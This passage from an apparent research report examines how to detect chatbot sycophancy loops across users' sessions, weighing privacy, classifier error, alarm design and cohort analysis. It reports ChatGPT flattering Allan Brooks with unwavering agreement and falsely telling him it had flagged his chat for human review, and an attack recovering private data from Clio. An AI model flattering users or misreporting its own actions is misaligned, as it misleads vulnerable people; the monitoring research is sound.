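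With a window of several weeks, an analyst can estimate a user's baseline, test the order of sessions, count how often a note returns, or compare chats before and after an edit to custom instructions. An account login is usually enough for this, and a cookie may be if it lasts that long. A hashed IP address is much riskier. Zhu and colleagues grouped WildChat sessions by IP address and required at least ten sessions over at least 15 days for their core group, which left 2,032 of their 7,955 users.

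An analyst needs a person's whole history to answer the hardest questions. To find out whether Ruth's confidence began with a compliment, the analyst has to see her first session. Tracing a habit of phrasing also requires the early sessions, since a timeline that starts at the tenth would show only the settled habit. For loops that run through stored memory, the complete history of one account should be enough, including deleted chats if the company still has them.

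Tracing a person's belief across sessions requires the history from every account they have used, ideally including those with other companies' chatbots. No single provider has that record. The user may be able to supply most of it by giving researchers the logs from each account, but people who agree may differ from those who don't.

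## What linkage costs in privacy and how the cost can be reduced

A chat history complete enough to show where Ruth's belief began would also reveal a lot more about her. Her first chat gives her job, her second probably names her town, and her third suggests how close she is to retirement. The order of someone's chats, which researchers need to study drift, can reveal even more. Suppose a woman asks about folic acid in March, nausea at work in April, and how to give her mother bad news in May. Anyone who reads these ordinary questions in sequence will probably infer that she was pregnant and lost the pregnancy, though she mentioned neither.

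For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. About a quarter of these disclosures concerned work or education, 11.6% concerned mood or personality, and physical health and family relationships each accounted for roughly 4%. The first half of an average history contained 52.2% of its disclosures, so the second half added almost as many as the first.

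They then removed messages in which people stated things such as their age, gender or religion, and had an open model guess the country, gender and age bracket of each of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model was right, it had typically settled on its answer within the first 5% of the history for gender and country, but needed 70% for age. A long timeline therefore adds more information about age than about gender or country.

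The country score may overstate the method's accuracy, because many of the Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese and the paper does not make clear whether the researchers also removed place names. The model also misclassified nearly half of the women as men and correctly identified nobody over 45. An analyst who used such guesses to compare loops between men and women would violate people's privacy and get an inaccurate comparison.

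### The arguments for and against linking

The main argument for linking chats is that some harm is invisible in single chats, as with the advice about Ruth's pension. OpenAI's safety summaries rest on the same reasoning. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a related case in which Anthropic's tool for summarising large numbers of conversations exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke the company's rules. That pattern ran across accounts rather than through one person's history, but a monitor that scored single chats would have missed it too.

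The best argument against linkage is that a company would have to link millions of people's chats to find the users in loops, and nobody knows how many there are, perhaps very few. Scripted users and volunteers can show how loops work without linking anyone else's chats. This is a strong objection to monitoring everyone permanently, but a weaker one to a limited study, because measuring how common loops are requires a sample of ordinary users.

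Exposure is the most obvious risk. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbot provider WotNot left more than 340,000 private chat logs on an unprotected cloud system. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that chatbot sites sent conversation titles and even verbatim prompts to third-party trackers, and that many also sent the user's email address. A tracker that receives the address with each title could build a crude timeline of the user's conversations. A linkage study would give a thief little extra chat text, because the provider already stores every chat under the user's account, but it may create new information, such as a list of the users most likely to hold delusions.

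A company could also put such a list to other uses. Zaman and Garimella warn that chatbots funded by advertising could target people using inferred profiles, and a score for how readily someone responds to flattery would have obvious commercial value. The usual safeguard is strict internal limits. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI used an identifier to connect users' survey answers with classifier results, but not to connect either to any other metadata. This shows that a narrow link is feasible, although a company could later remove limits it had set for itself.

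Internal rules offer less protection against legal seizure, because a court can demand records regardless of what the company promised. The best protection is to keep fewer records.

Linkage may also discourage people from using a chatbot for the things they most need to discuss. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive. If people knew that a program was scoring their chats for signs of delusion, some might stop mentioning their beliefs or move to temporary chats, and a study that relied on linkage would lose the users it most needed to follow. People do disclose a great deal despite their worries, as the volunteers' histories show, but the volunteers presumably wrote most of those messages before they knew about the study they later joined, so their openness is weak evidence of how people behave when they expect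 scrutiny.

### Whether memory has already linked the user

A product with memory has already linked a user's sessions. One can therefore argue that a loop study reading the same sessions under the same account creates no new link, so it is too late to object to the linkage on privacy grounds.

Permission to personalise a product does not extend to surveillance. Ruth may have left memory on to avoid describing her shop repeatedly, without agreeing to be scored for signs of delusion. The two uses also need different information. When OpenAI launched memory, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering details such as a user's health unless the user asked it to. A detector for delusions would look for those details. Ruth can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers and delete those memories, but she couldn't see or delete a risk score unless the company built a way to do so.

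This answer seems right about scoring individuals. The original argument still has some merit in the narrower case where the company tests its own feature. If a product inserts old notes into new prompts, its maker should find out whether the notes make the answers worse, and an average over many users is enough for that.

### Calculating first and releasing only aggregates

Many of the methods in this report require a person's sessions to be kept in order only until a number has been calculated. One example is the earlier check for affected sessions that occur back to back. If three of Ruth's ten sessions are affected, chance would produce 0.6 such pairs on average. If she has two, her score is the excess over chance divided by the nine adjacent pairs of sessions in her history, or (2 − 0.6)/9 = 0.16. A program could calculate this score for every user, average the scores and discard the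 timelines, without anyone reading a chat.

Before Hicke and Tomlinson received their Copilot conversations, filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses. After classification, the researchers analysed files that contained only labels and measurements. An analyst working this way can't easily read the chats behind a strange result. They tested their classifier for completed tasks on public WildChat conversations instead of the Copilot ones, and found that two human annotators agreed on only 62% of them. Public chats are a useful substitute, but they may not contain the private, months-long exchanges in which a loop would matter most.

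They also reported only aggregates over more than 200 users. With a minimum group size like this, a study can still estimate the average loop effect or compare large groups, such as people with memory on and off, but it has difficulty reporting on rare loops. If one user in 10,000 has a strong loop, a study needs two million users before it can report on 200 such people.

Reporting only on large groups can also fail to protect privacy when someone compares two releases. Suppose a provider reports that 31 of 201 users were affected, then reports 30 of 200 after Ruth closes her account. Anyone who knows that only Ruth left can work out that she was affected.

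### Shorter links, shorter storage and consent

A provider can replace account names with random codes and change the codes every few weeks. If the codes change every four weeks, someone who chats twice a week has eight sessions under each code, so seven of every eight pairs of consecutive sessions stay linked. However, such short histories need the corrections described earlier, and the study can't follow a note that stays in memory for months. One compromise would be to carry forward a running count of affected sessions, but not the sessions themselves.

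Pham and colleagues found that wording alone can sometimes identify a returning user, so new codes offer less protection if the text stays attached.

If a provider scores each chat and then deletes the text, an analyst can still use the dates and scores to estimate drift and the link between successive sessions. But the analyst can't rescore the chats with a better classifier or rerun an old request with its memory removed. The provider could run those tests before deleting the text, or keep the full text only for users who agree.

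With consent, researchers can also study much longer histories, including logs from several companies. Anthropic tells people who take part in its interview studies that it may analyse their answers from different studies together and combine them with aggregated summaries of their Claude usage. Repeated interviews could measure a change in belief directly. However, researchers can't use volunteers to estimate how common loops are in the whole population. People may withhold histories that embarrass them, or come forward because a chatbot harmed them, as many participants in Moore and colleagues' study did.

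### What Clio can and cannot see

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, takes a random sample of conversations and processes them in four main steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. A program groups similar summaries, then discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and short description for each remaining group.
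4. A final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated judge found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.

Tamkin and colleagues describe no step in Clio that links conversations from the same account. If Clio sampled ten of Ruth's chats, it would treat them as separate records and might put them in ten different groups. Her account would matter only when Clio counted the people in each group. At that point it would drop a group of a hundred nearly identical chats from her alone, even though they might be the clearest sign of a loop. Clio can estimate how common flattery is and whether it becomes more common from month to month, but not whether flattery in one of Ruth's chats leads to more in the next. The researchers also say Clio is not useful for finding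 rare behaviours.

A modified version of Clio could summarise each user's timeline instead of each conversation. The minimum number of accounts would then ensure that many people shared any pattern it reported, such as practical questions giving way to talk of a special gift. This would be difficult because Clio's summaries already left out some requests when a single long conversation covered several topics.

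Anthropic also runs Clio for safety investigations, with weaker privacy protections. These runs omit the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio's insights are never about a specific individual, but this applies to the general usage studies, not the safety runs.

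Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that the company let three outside institutions run their own studies through the tool in 2026. Independent researchers could therefore propose a study of timelines, if Anthropic agreed to link them. The protections still depend on models following instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted. An audit for Anthropic's pilot found no way to re-identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not consider an attacker with the capabilities they had.

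### Differential privacy for a whole user

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever an attacker already knows. It adds random noise to results so that they reveal very little about whether any one record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to summaries of chatbot use. In their definition, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one record, M is the procedure that produces the results, and E is any set of possible results. The procedure is private if

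Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ allows a small departure from the limit that ε sets. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding a record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely.

The protection differential privacy gives a person depends on what counts as a record. *Urania* treats each conversation as a record, so the guarantee for a person weakens with each conversation they contribute. With δ = 0, ten conversations at ε = 1 give a combined ε of 10. The maximum factor by which the person's data can change the probability of any result then rises from 2.72 to about 22,000. A loop study needs user-level differential privacy, which treats everything from one person as a single record.

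Suppose a program calculates one value between 0 and 1 for each of n users, and the study publishes the mean. If n is fixed and public, changing one person's entire history can move the mean by at most 1/n. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, makes the mean private if the noise has scale

1 / (n × ε).

The table uses ε = 1 and compares the noise with ordinary sampling error for a behaviour that affects 10% of users.

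| Users | Noise scale | Range of 95% of the noise | 95% sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | ±0.06 | ±0.083 |
| 200 | 0.005 | ±0.015 | ±0.042 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | ±0.0003 | ±0.006 |

With 10,000 users, the noise added to protect privacy is far smaller than the uncertainty the study already has. With 50 users, the two are of similar size. The noise is inversely proportional to the number of users, while sampling error is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number, so the noise matters most in small groups. A loop that raises the chance of flattery by three percentage points would be easy to detect through the noise in the large group, but not in the small one. Protecting privacy therefore makes rare loops harder to study than common ones, because they affect fewer users.

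A real study would need more noise than the table shows. The score for back-to-back sessions can be negative, and allowing values from −1 to 1 doubles the noise. Splitting the same total ε evenly among 20 published results multiplies the noise in each by 20. For 50 users, the noise scale would rise from 0.02 to 0.4, making the results useless. If linkage misses that two accounts belong to one person, that person counts as two users and gets only half the intended protection.

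Work on private chat analysis has so far focused on what people ask for. *Urania* groups conversations, adds noise when selecting common keywords, and writes its summaries from those keywords alone. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied the method to requests for images from Google's Nano Banana. Similar tools could count users with a given pattern, but someone would first have to turn each user's timeline into a single record. Differential privacy also protects only the published results. The company would still hold the original chats, which a thief or a court could obtain.

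### What survives deletion

According to the passages of OpenAI's Memory FAQ quoted in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), a saved memory can outlast its chat, with no stated time limit, until the user deletes the memory as well. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off references to past chats, OpenAI also schedules the information it took from them for deletion within 30 days. These passages differ from the article's headline, according to which a memory summary can survive for 30 more days after the user deletes the chat.

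According to the FAQ, turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again. Ruth could therefore delete the line about her gift for analysis and later find a similar one, created from the chat that first praised her. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something fully to delete every source that contains it, including archived chats and files, and to disconnect any apps that may hold it.

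When a user deletes data, researchers should remove the scores as well as the text, although they can't withdraw an average they have already published. They could leave an empty marker in place of a deleted session so that the analyst doesn't treat the sessions on either side as consecutive. But the marker would also record that the user had deleted something, so it should expire too.

### European data law and American court orders

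In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how a company can reuse the links that memory has already made between a user's sessions. Article 5 requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. It treats scientific research and statistics as compatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards, such as collecting no more data than they need. A study that publishes averages may well qualify if it also has a legal basis, but an alarm about one person's chats is much harder to describe as research.

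The GDPR still applies to Ruth's timeline after the provider replaces her name with a code. Under Recital 26, such data remain personal if someone could use additional information to connect them to her, and the provider holds that information. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that coded data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. This might apply to outside researchers if they received only scores. Full transcripts would be riskier, because people mention employers, towns and relatives in them.

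Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data extra protection and generally requires explicit consent or another specific exception, such as research under EU or national law. A score for delusional thinking would probably count as health data even if the user never mentioned a diagnosis. A score attached to Ruth's account is itself information about her, so Zaman and Garimella seem to go too far when they say, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, that the GDPR offers virtually no protection against inferred data. But Ruth may find it hard to learn that the score exists or to challenge it.

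Court orders can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended for new chats in September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing such details would protect linked histories much less than users might expect. If a provider routinely discarded linked timelines after calculating its scores, it would have no ready-made histories to hand over, although a preservation order could stop it from discarding any more.

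## Scoring sessions and raising an alarm about one timeline

A provider that keeps only the scores and deletes the chats can't reread them to check a strange result, so its scoring method matters a great deal. Scoring usually starts with a judge, a program that reads messages and marks each one for a particular behaviour. The judge may be a classifier trained for the task or a general language model with written instructions.

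### From messages to a session score

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* uses the second method. Its 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1, are instructions to a language model. One has the model check whether the assistant's message contains a pet name such as "honey" and answer yes, no or unsure. The model receives earlier messages as context but classifies only the last one.

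Five broad classifiers first check the whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 look for specific behaviours, and each runs only if a related broad classifier finds something. This saves a lot of computing, but Ruth's question about sales and the moon would probably trigger none of the five, so the other 20 would not examine the flattery in the reply.

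To combine the message scores, the researchers counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was positive, and they acknowledge that this produces more false positives in long chats. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of harmless chats with ten messages and 63% of those with a hundred. A user whose chats grow longer would seem to drift even if the chatbot's behaviour stayed the same.

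The share of flagged messages doesn't have this problem, but a single reckless answer about a pension barely changes it in a chat of 200 messages. Keeping both the share and the score of the worst message is safer. For a behaviour cluster, the judge should also mark each behaviour separately before anyone combines the marks, since a score for flattery alone would understate the problem in Ruth's third session.

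The last step is to put the scores in date order. For heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, the researchers calculated each user's daily share of positive conversations and fitted a straight line to it. They included only people with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small group sloped upwards. Among thousands of users, some lines would slope upwards by chance, and the researchers say they could not tell whether the real increases came from the model or from events in people's lives.

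### Errors that follow the user

If a judge makes mistakes at random, a loop will usually look weaker than it is. Suppose 10% of sessions are affected and the true r, the effect of one session on the next, is 0.3. A judge that catches 90% of affected sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the others would give an estimate of about 0.17.

Errors that recur with the same user can have the opposite effect. A judge may mistake the ordinary warmth of a dialect for flattery, or a character's lines in a role play for the chatbot's own opinion. Suppose there is no loop, the true rate is 10% for every user in every session, and the judge catches every affected session. It also wrongly flags 5% of unaffected sessions for most users, but 50% for the one user in five whose style causes these errors. In the pooled data, the judge would flag 34% of sessions that follow a flagged session and 19% of those that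 don't.

This is another form of user heterogeneity, but here the lasting difference is in how the judge scores each user. A separate baseline for each user removes it, with the usual corrections for short histories. A baseline won't help with someone who takes up role play for six weeks and then stops, because the error is temporary, like the divorce in the earlier example.

Asking the judge several times doesn't help much with this kind of error. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) had a model evaluate each dialogue five times and compared three thresholds for raising an alarm. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of five would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But a judge that misreads a dialect will probably misread it all five times. The test also used only 30 dialogues, all written by Claude,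 so it provides little evidence about how real people's styles affect the errors.

A judge that reads earlier sessions before scoring the current one can create a loop in the scores. If it has seen the chatbot praise Ruth extravagantly in March, it may mistake a neutral reply in April for more extravagant praise. But without the earlier sessions, it would probably miss what was wrong with the pension advice. One solution is to score each session twice, once without the history and once with it. The first score can go into the statistical model, and the second can help a reviewer decide what to read.

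### When the judge or the chatbot changes

A new judge can make every user seem to drift on the same day. If the old judge caught 60% of affected sessions and the new one catches 90%, a behaviour that stays at 10% of sessions will appear to rise from 6% to 9%. OpenAI has warned of a similar problem with its estimates of mental health emergencies among users, saying that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones" (quoted in Georgetown Law, 2025).

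The simplest precaution is to keep the judge's model, instructions and settings the same throughout the study. A model that the researchers can store themselves is safer than a hosted one, which a company may change or withdraw. If they have to replace the judge, they should rescore the old logs with the new one. If they no longer have the old text because of retention rules, they can have both judges score a sample of recent chats and use the difference to adjust the older scores.

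Even a frozen judge can become less accurate when the chatbot changes. A new version may flatter people in ways the judge doesn't recognise, and the scores would then fall without any improvement in behaviour. Only people reading the chats can find this out, and they need to read early, middle and late sessions under each version of the chatbot, including some with low scores. If they check only the sessions that triggered an alarm, they will see mostly late sessions with high scores and learn nothing about what the judge missed earlier. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the judge's false-positive rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430 unaffected sessions from each period.

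The judge should not see dates or version names, and it should receive the sessions in random order. A language model may have learned from its training data that ChatGPT was sycophantic in late April 2025, so it may mark chats from that week more harshly. Hiding the date only partly solves this, because people mention elections and holidays in their chats.

### Adding up weak signs

An alarm based on single sessions either misses small increases or goes off at every odd conversation. A cumulative sum, which factories use to detect when a machine is drifting out of adjustment, avoids this by adding up small excesses across sessions until the total is hard to dismiss as chance.

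Suppose the chatbot normally flatters users like Ruth in 10% of its messages, and the provider wants to know if this rises to 30%. It sets a reference value k halfway between the two, at 0.2. After each session, it adds the new score x(t) to the running total S and subtracts k. If the result is negative, the total returns to zero:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k).

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, here 0.6. The scores below are invented.

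| Session | Share of messages flagged | Share minus 0.2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.7 |

The alarm goes off after session 10, although no session scored above 0.4. If the total could fall below zero, a long run of good sessions would push it so low that the chatbot could then misbehave for weeks before the total reached the limit. The last zero also gives a rough date for the change, here just after session 5, so a reviewer can look for a note or an edited instruction from around then.

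A lower limit would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms. Choosing a baseline is harder. If the provider keeps updating it from the user's recent sessions, a slow loop will raise the baseline along with the scores and may never trigger the alarm. A baseline from similar users avoids this, but it will produce repeated alarms about people whose style the judge scores inaccurately. The provider should also subtract any change that affected all users in the same week, or a bad model release will set off millions of alarms. Even then, an alarm is evidence only of drift, which may not come from a loop.

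### What the classifiers found in Allan Brooks's chats

In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, applied existing classifiers to the ChatGPT conversations of Allan Brooks, the Canadian who thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Brooks gave him permission to analyse more than a million words of these chats from May 2025. The classifiers came from the collection that OpenAI and MIT had published two months earlier. According to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

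Each of these figures is a single percentage, so it can't show whether the behaviour was rising. But if the sample was spread evenly over the 21 days of the episode, the figure for unwavering agreement does limit how late that behaviour could have begun. Suppose the provider had scored each day for unwavering agreement and used the same cumulative sum as for Ruth. The scores for the first five days could add up to at most 5 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.6 without triggering the alarm. Even if ChatGPT had agreed unwaveringly in every message on the other 16 days, the average would have been 17.6/21, or 84%. The reported figure is above 85%, so the alarm would have gone off by the fifth day. Sampling error could add a day or two.

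The normal rate of 10% in that calculation comes from an invented example. If ChatGPT agreed almost as readily with everyone that month, the same rule would have flagged most of its users. Running the classifiers on a few thousand ordinary chats from the same weeks would show how unusual Brooks's chats were.

It is also unclear how much of the episode crossed between sessions. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) describes a single 300-hour conversation, while Zeff refers to several. If most of it happened in one chat, a session score would reduce three weeks to one number, and daily scores would be more useful. The case shows that a judge can recognise severe sycophancy, but it is weak evidence about cross-session loops.

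Detection was probably not the main obstacle. Nolan quotes Adler as saying that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff says it is unclear whether the company was running such classifiers on chats at the time. When Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it had reported the conversation for human review, but Adler confirmed with OpenAI that the chatbot could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the support team about psychological harm and received advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

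### Why most alarms would be false

Brooks's chats were extreme, and a detector for all users would have to find much rarer and subtler cases among very many harmless ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in a harmful loop, and a detector catches 90% of such users but raises a false alarm about 1% of everyone else. For a million users, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | In a harmful loop | Not in one | All users |
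|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 10,000 people, and only 90 of those alarms are correct, fewer than one in a hundred. Raising its sensitivity to 100% would add only ten correct alarms. For half of its alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

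Nobody knows the rate of harmful loops. The closest published figures concern users' mental health. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that, in a given week, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At a rate of 0.07%, about 6% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. But a user with these signs isn't necessarily in a loop, since they may be unwell for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. A user in a loop like Ruth's may also show no such signs.

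The false-alarm rate has to refer to a fixed period. If the detector checks every user monthly and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly flag about 11% of unaffected users within a year.

A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates, applying it to the 10,089 flagged users would keep 81 of the 90 true cases and about 100 of the false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. Running the same judge again would not achieve this, because it would probably misclassify the same users. Rerunning a user's requests without the stored memory is a better second test, because it checks whether the memory is causing the behaviour instead of scoring the same text again.

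Detectors that look good before release can fail in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal validation but, in hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already found. Similarly, a loop detector trained on the chats of people who later complained could learn to recognise the moment when a user grows suspicious, which is too late to be of much use.

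How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on how it responds to an alarm. It could stop using one doubtful note for a while, which would have little effect on a user who was never in a loop. Having an employee read the chats is much more intrusive, and telling a relative is more intrusive still. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature of this last kind. Adults can name someone the company may notify, and trained reviewers are involved as well as automated systems. For loops, a score as noisy as those described here may be good enough to estimate an average over thousands of users but still be a poor reason to contact any one of them.

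### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI already runs one detector that works across sessions, the safety summaries it announced on 14 May 2026. In them, a model trained for safety reasoning notes signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses the summaries only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI doesn't specify how long it keeps them. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a summary, how much earlier context it should consider and how long the summary should keep influencing replies.

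OpenAI's published results come from its own tests on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the improvements are relative, 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%, which would leave very different numbers of people at risk.

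In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. On a scale that starts at 1, an accuracy average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had small flaws, or that about one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The second would be much more worrying, because a false summary about violent intentions could affect several later chats. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring about everyday quality, but it doesn't show how often the system writes a summary about someone who is in no danger.

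Outside tests would be valuable here. Adler, quoted in a Santa Clara University article, observes that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. This tendency is no reason to dismiss the results, but they don't establish how the system performs with real users.

The summaries record danger in the user's situation, whereas a loop detector has to find a pattern in the chatbot's behaviour. Ruth isn't suicidal or violent, so the system should write nothing about her, however often ChatGPT praises her gift for analysis. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that comes closer, because it searches real conversations for things the model has done wrong. But it finds them through users' responses, and a user who enjoys flattery may never object.

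Safety summaries also make loops harder to detect, because a summary is stored memory and can change the replies that a detector scores. If ChatGPT becomes more guarded after a distressing conversation, the summary may lower the flattery scores in that user's sessions, even if an old note or the user's own beliefs are still pushing them up. An analyst would need to know which sessions had a summary in the prompt before treating the drop as the end of a loop.

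## Following cohorts of users over time

To measure how thousands of users change, researchers need to follow a cohort, which is a group of users who share a starting point, such as a first session in the same week. Moore and colleagues' 19 chat logs are not a cohort, because people joined the collection after they had come to harm.

### Who enters and when the clock starts

*Cohort Query Processing* (2016), a paper on analysing activity logs, calls the event that starts each user's clock the "birth action" and measures the user's "age" from it. The natural birth action for a loop study is the first session, and which session counts as first depends on what carries the loop between sessions. For stored memory, the clock should start at the first session in which the account could save a note; for custom instructions, when the user first writes some; and for the user's beliefs, at their first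 conversation with any chatbot, which the provider may never see.

Researchers should not start following users at their first flattering session. Users would then enter the study at an unusually bad moment, and their next sessions would look better on average even if nothing had changed, because of regression to the mean. In the invented population used earlier, which has no loop, the share of affected sessions among users who entered because of one would fall from 100% in that session to 41% in the next. For the same reason, researchers should choose users based only on what they knew when those users entered.

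A cohort study should record time in both sessions and days. Sessions suit loops that run through stored memory, because a chatbot usually writes notes as a result of sessions. Days matter more when the loop runs through the user's beliefs, which can fade or meet contrary evidence between sessions. If one person has 50 sessions in a fortnight and another has 50 over a year, the memory system has had the same number of chances to save a compliment, but the second person has had far more time to get advice from someone else, such as an accountant.

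The length of follow-up should match the speed of the loop. If a note has to enter ten later prompts before it does much damage, and the user returns to the subject once a month, a four-week study will miss the damage.

### Experience, calendar date and joining date

Suppose a provider measures the share of sessions with flattery among people who joined in three different months.

| Joined in | Rate in April | Rate in May | Rate in June |
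|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| May | | 5% | 6% |
| June | | | 5% |

Everyone in the table starts at 5% and gains one percentage point a month. A loop could produce this pattern, but so could a chatbot that is getting worse by one point a month for everyone, if each month's newcomers are one point less prone to flattery than the previous month's. A larger sample would not help to choose between the two explanations, because both would produce exactly the same table.

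The reason is that the calendar date D always equals the joining date J plus the user's experience E, the time since joining. If each has a steady effect, the rate is a constant plus

αE + βD + γJ.

Adding any number k to α and γ and subtracting it from β changes the total by k(E + J − D), which is always zero. Each comparison an analyst can make therefore measures a mixture of two effects:

- Following the same users over time measures α + β, experience plus date.
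- Comparing long-standing users with newcomers on the same day measures α − γ, experience minus joining date.
- Comparing newcomers who joined on different dates measures β + γ, date plus joining date.

The last of these is just the first minus the second, so there are only two independent measurements for three unknowns.

Giving each user a separate baseline does not distinguish the effect of an event from the effect of time since registration. *Happy Birthday?* (2026), a study of a dating platform, had to separate the effect of a member's birthday from the steep decline in activity over the course of membership. For any one member, time since registration and time since the birthday increase together, so the study could separate the two effects only by comparing members with each other.

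Sudden changes are easier to attribute than steady ones. A bad model release makes every cohort's rate jump on the same date, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 presumably did. A loop that levels off after 20 sessions makes the curve bend at the same point in each user's history, whatever the date. Attributing steady changes requires an assumption. People who join a week apart are probably much alike, so setting γ to zero is often reasonable over a few weeks, but it can be badly wrong over several months or years.

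*Averaging Gone Wrong* (Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) reports that average comment length on Reddit fell over the years. When the researchers grouped users by the year of their first post, however, comments in every group became longer over time after an initial drop. The overall average fell because later groups wrote shorter comments. Without the grouping, the decline could be misread as people putting in less effort the longer they stayed.

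Counting users' experience in sessions breaks its exact link with the date, because when two people join on the same day, one may have had five sessions and the other 50. However, the analyst is then comparing light users with heavy users, who may have differed from the start.

### What changed among Copilot users

Hicke and Tomlinson's study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot is the best evidence on how large these differences can be. After the three-month exclusion described earlier, the study included only users who first appeared between April and September 2024. Because most people use a chatbot on only a few days, a random sample would have contained very few heavy users. The researchers therefore sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 or so with 50 or more. They divided the resulting 11,905 users into low (1 to 10 active days), middle (11 to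 25) and high activity (26 or more).

The researchers split each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. They measured how much people used Copilot, how long their sentences were, whether it completed their tasks, what they wanted from it and what subjects they discussed. Users changed little. Their sentences became 6% to 10% longer and task completion rose by 0% to 2%. The kinds of task that low-activity users brought did not change significantly.

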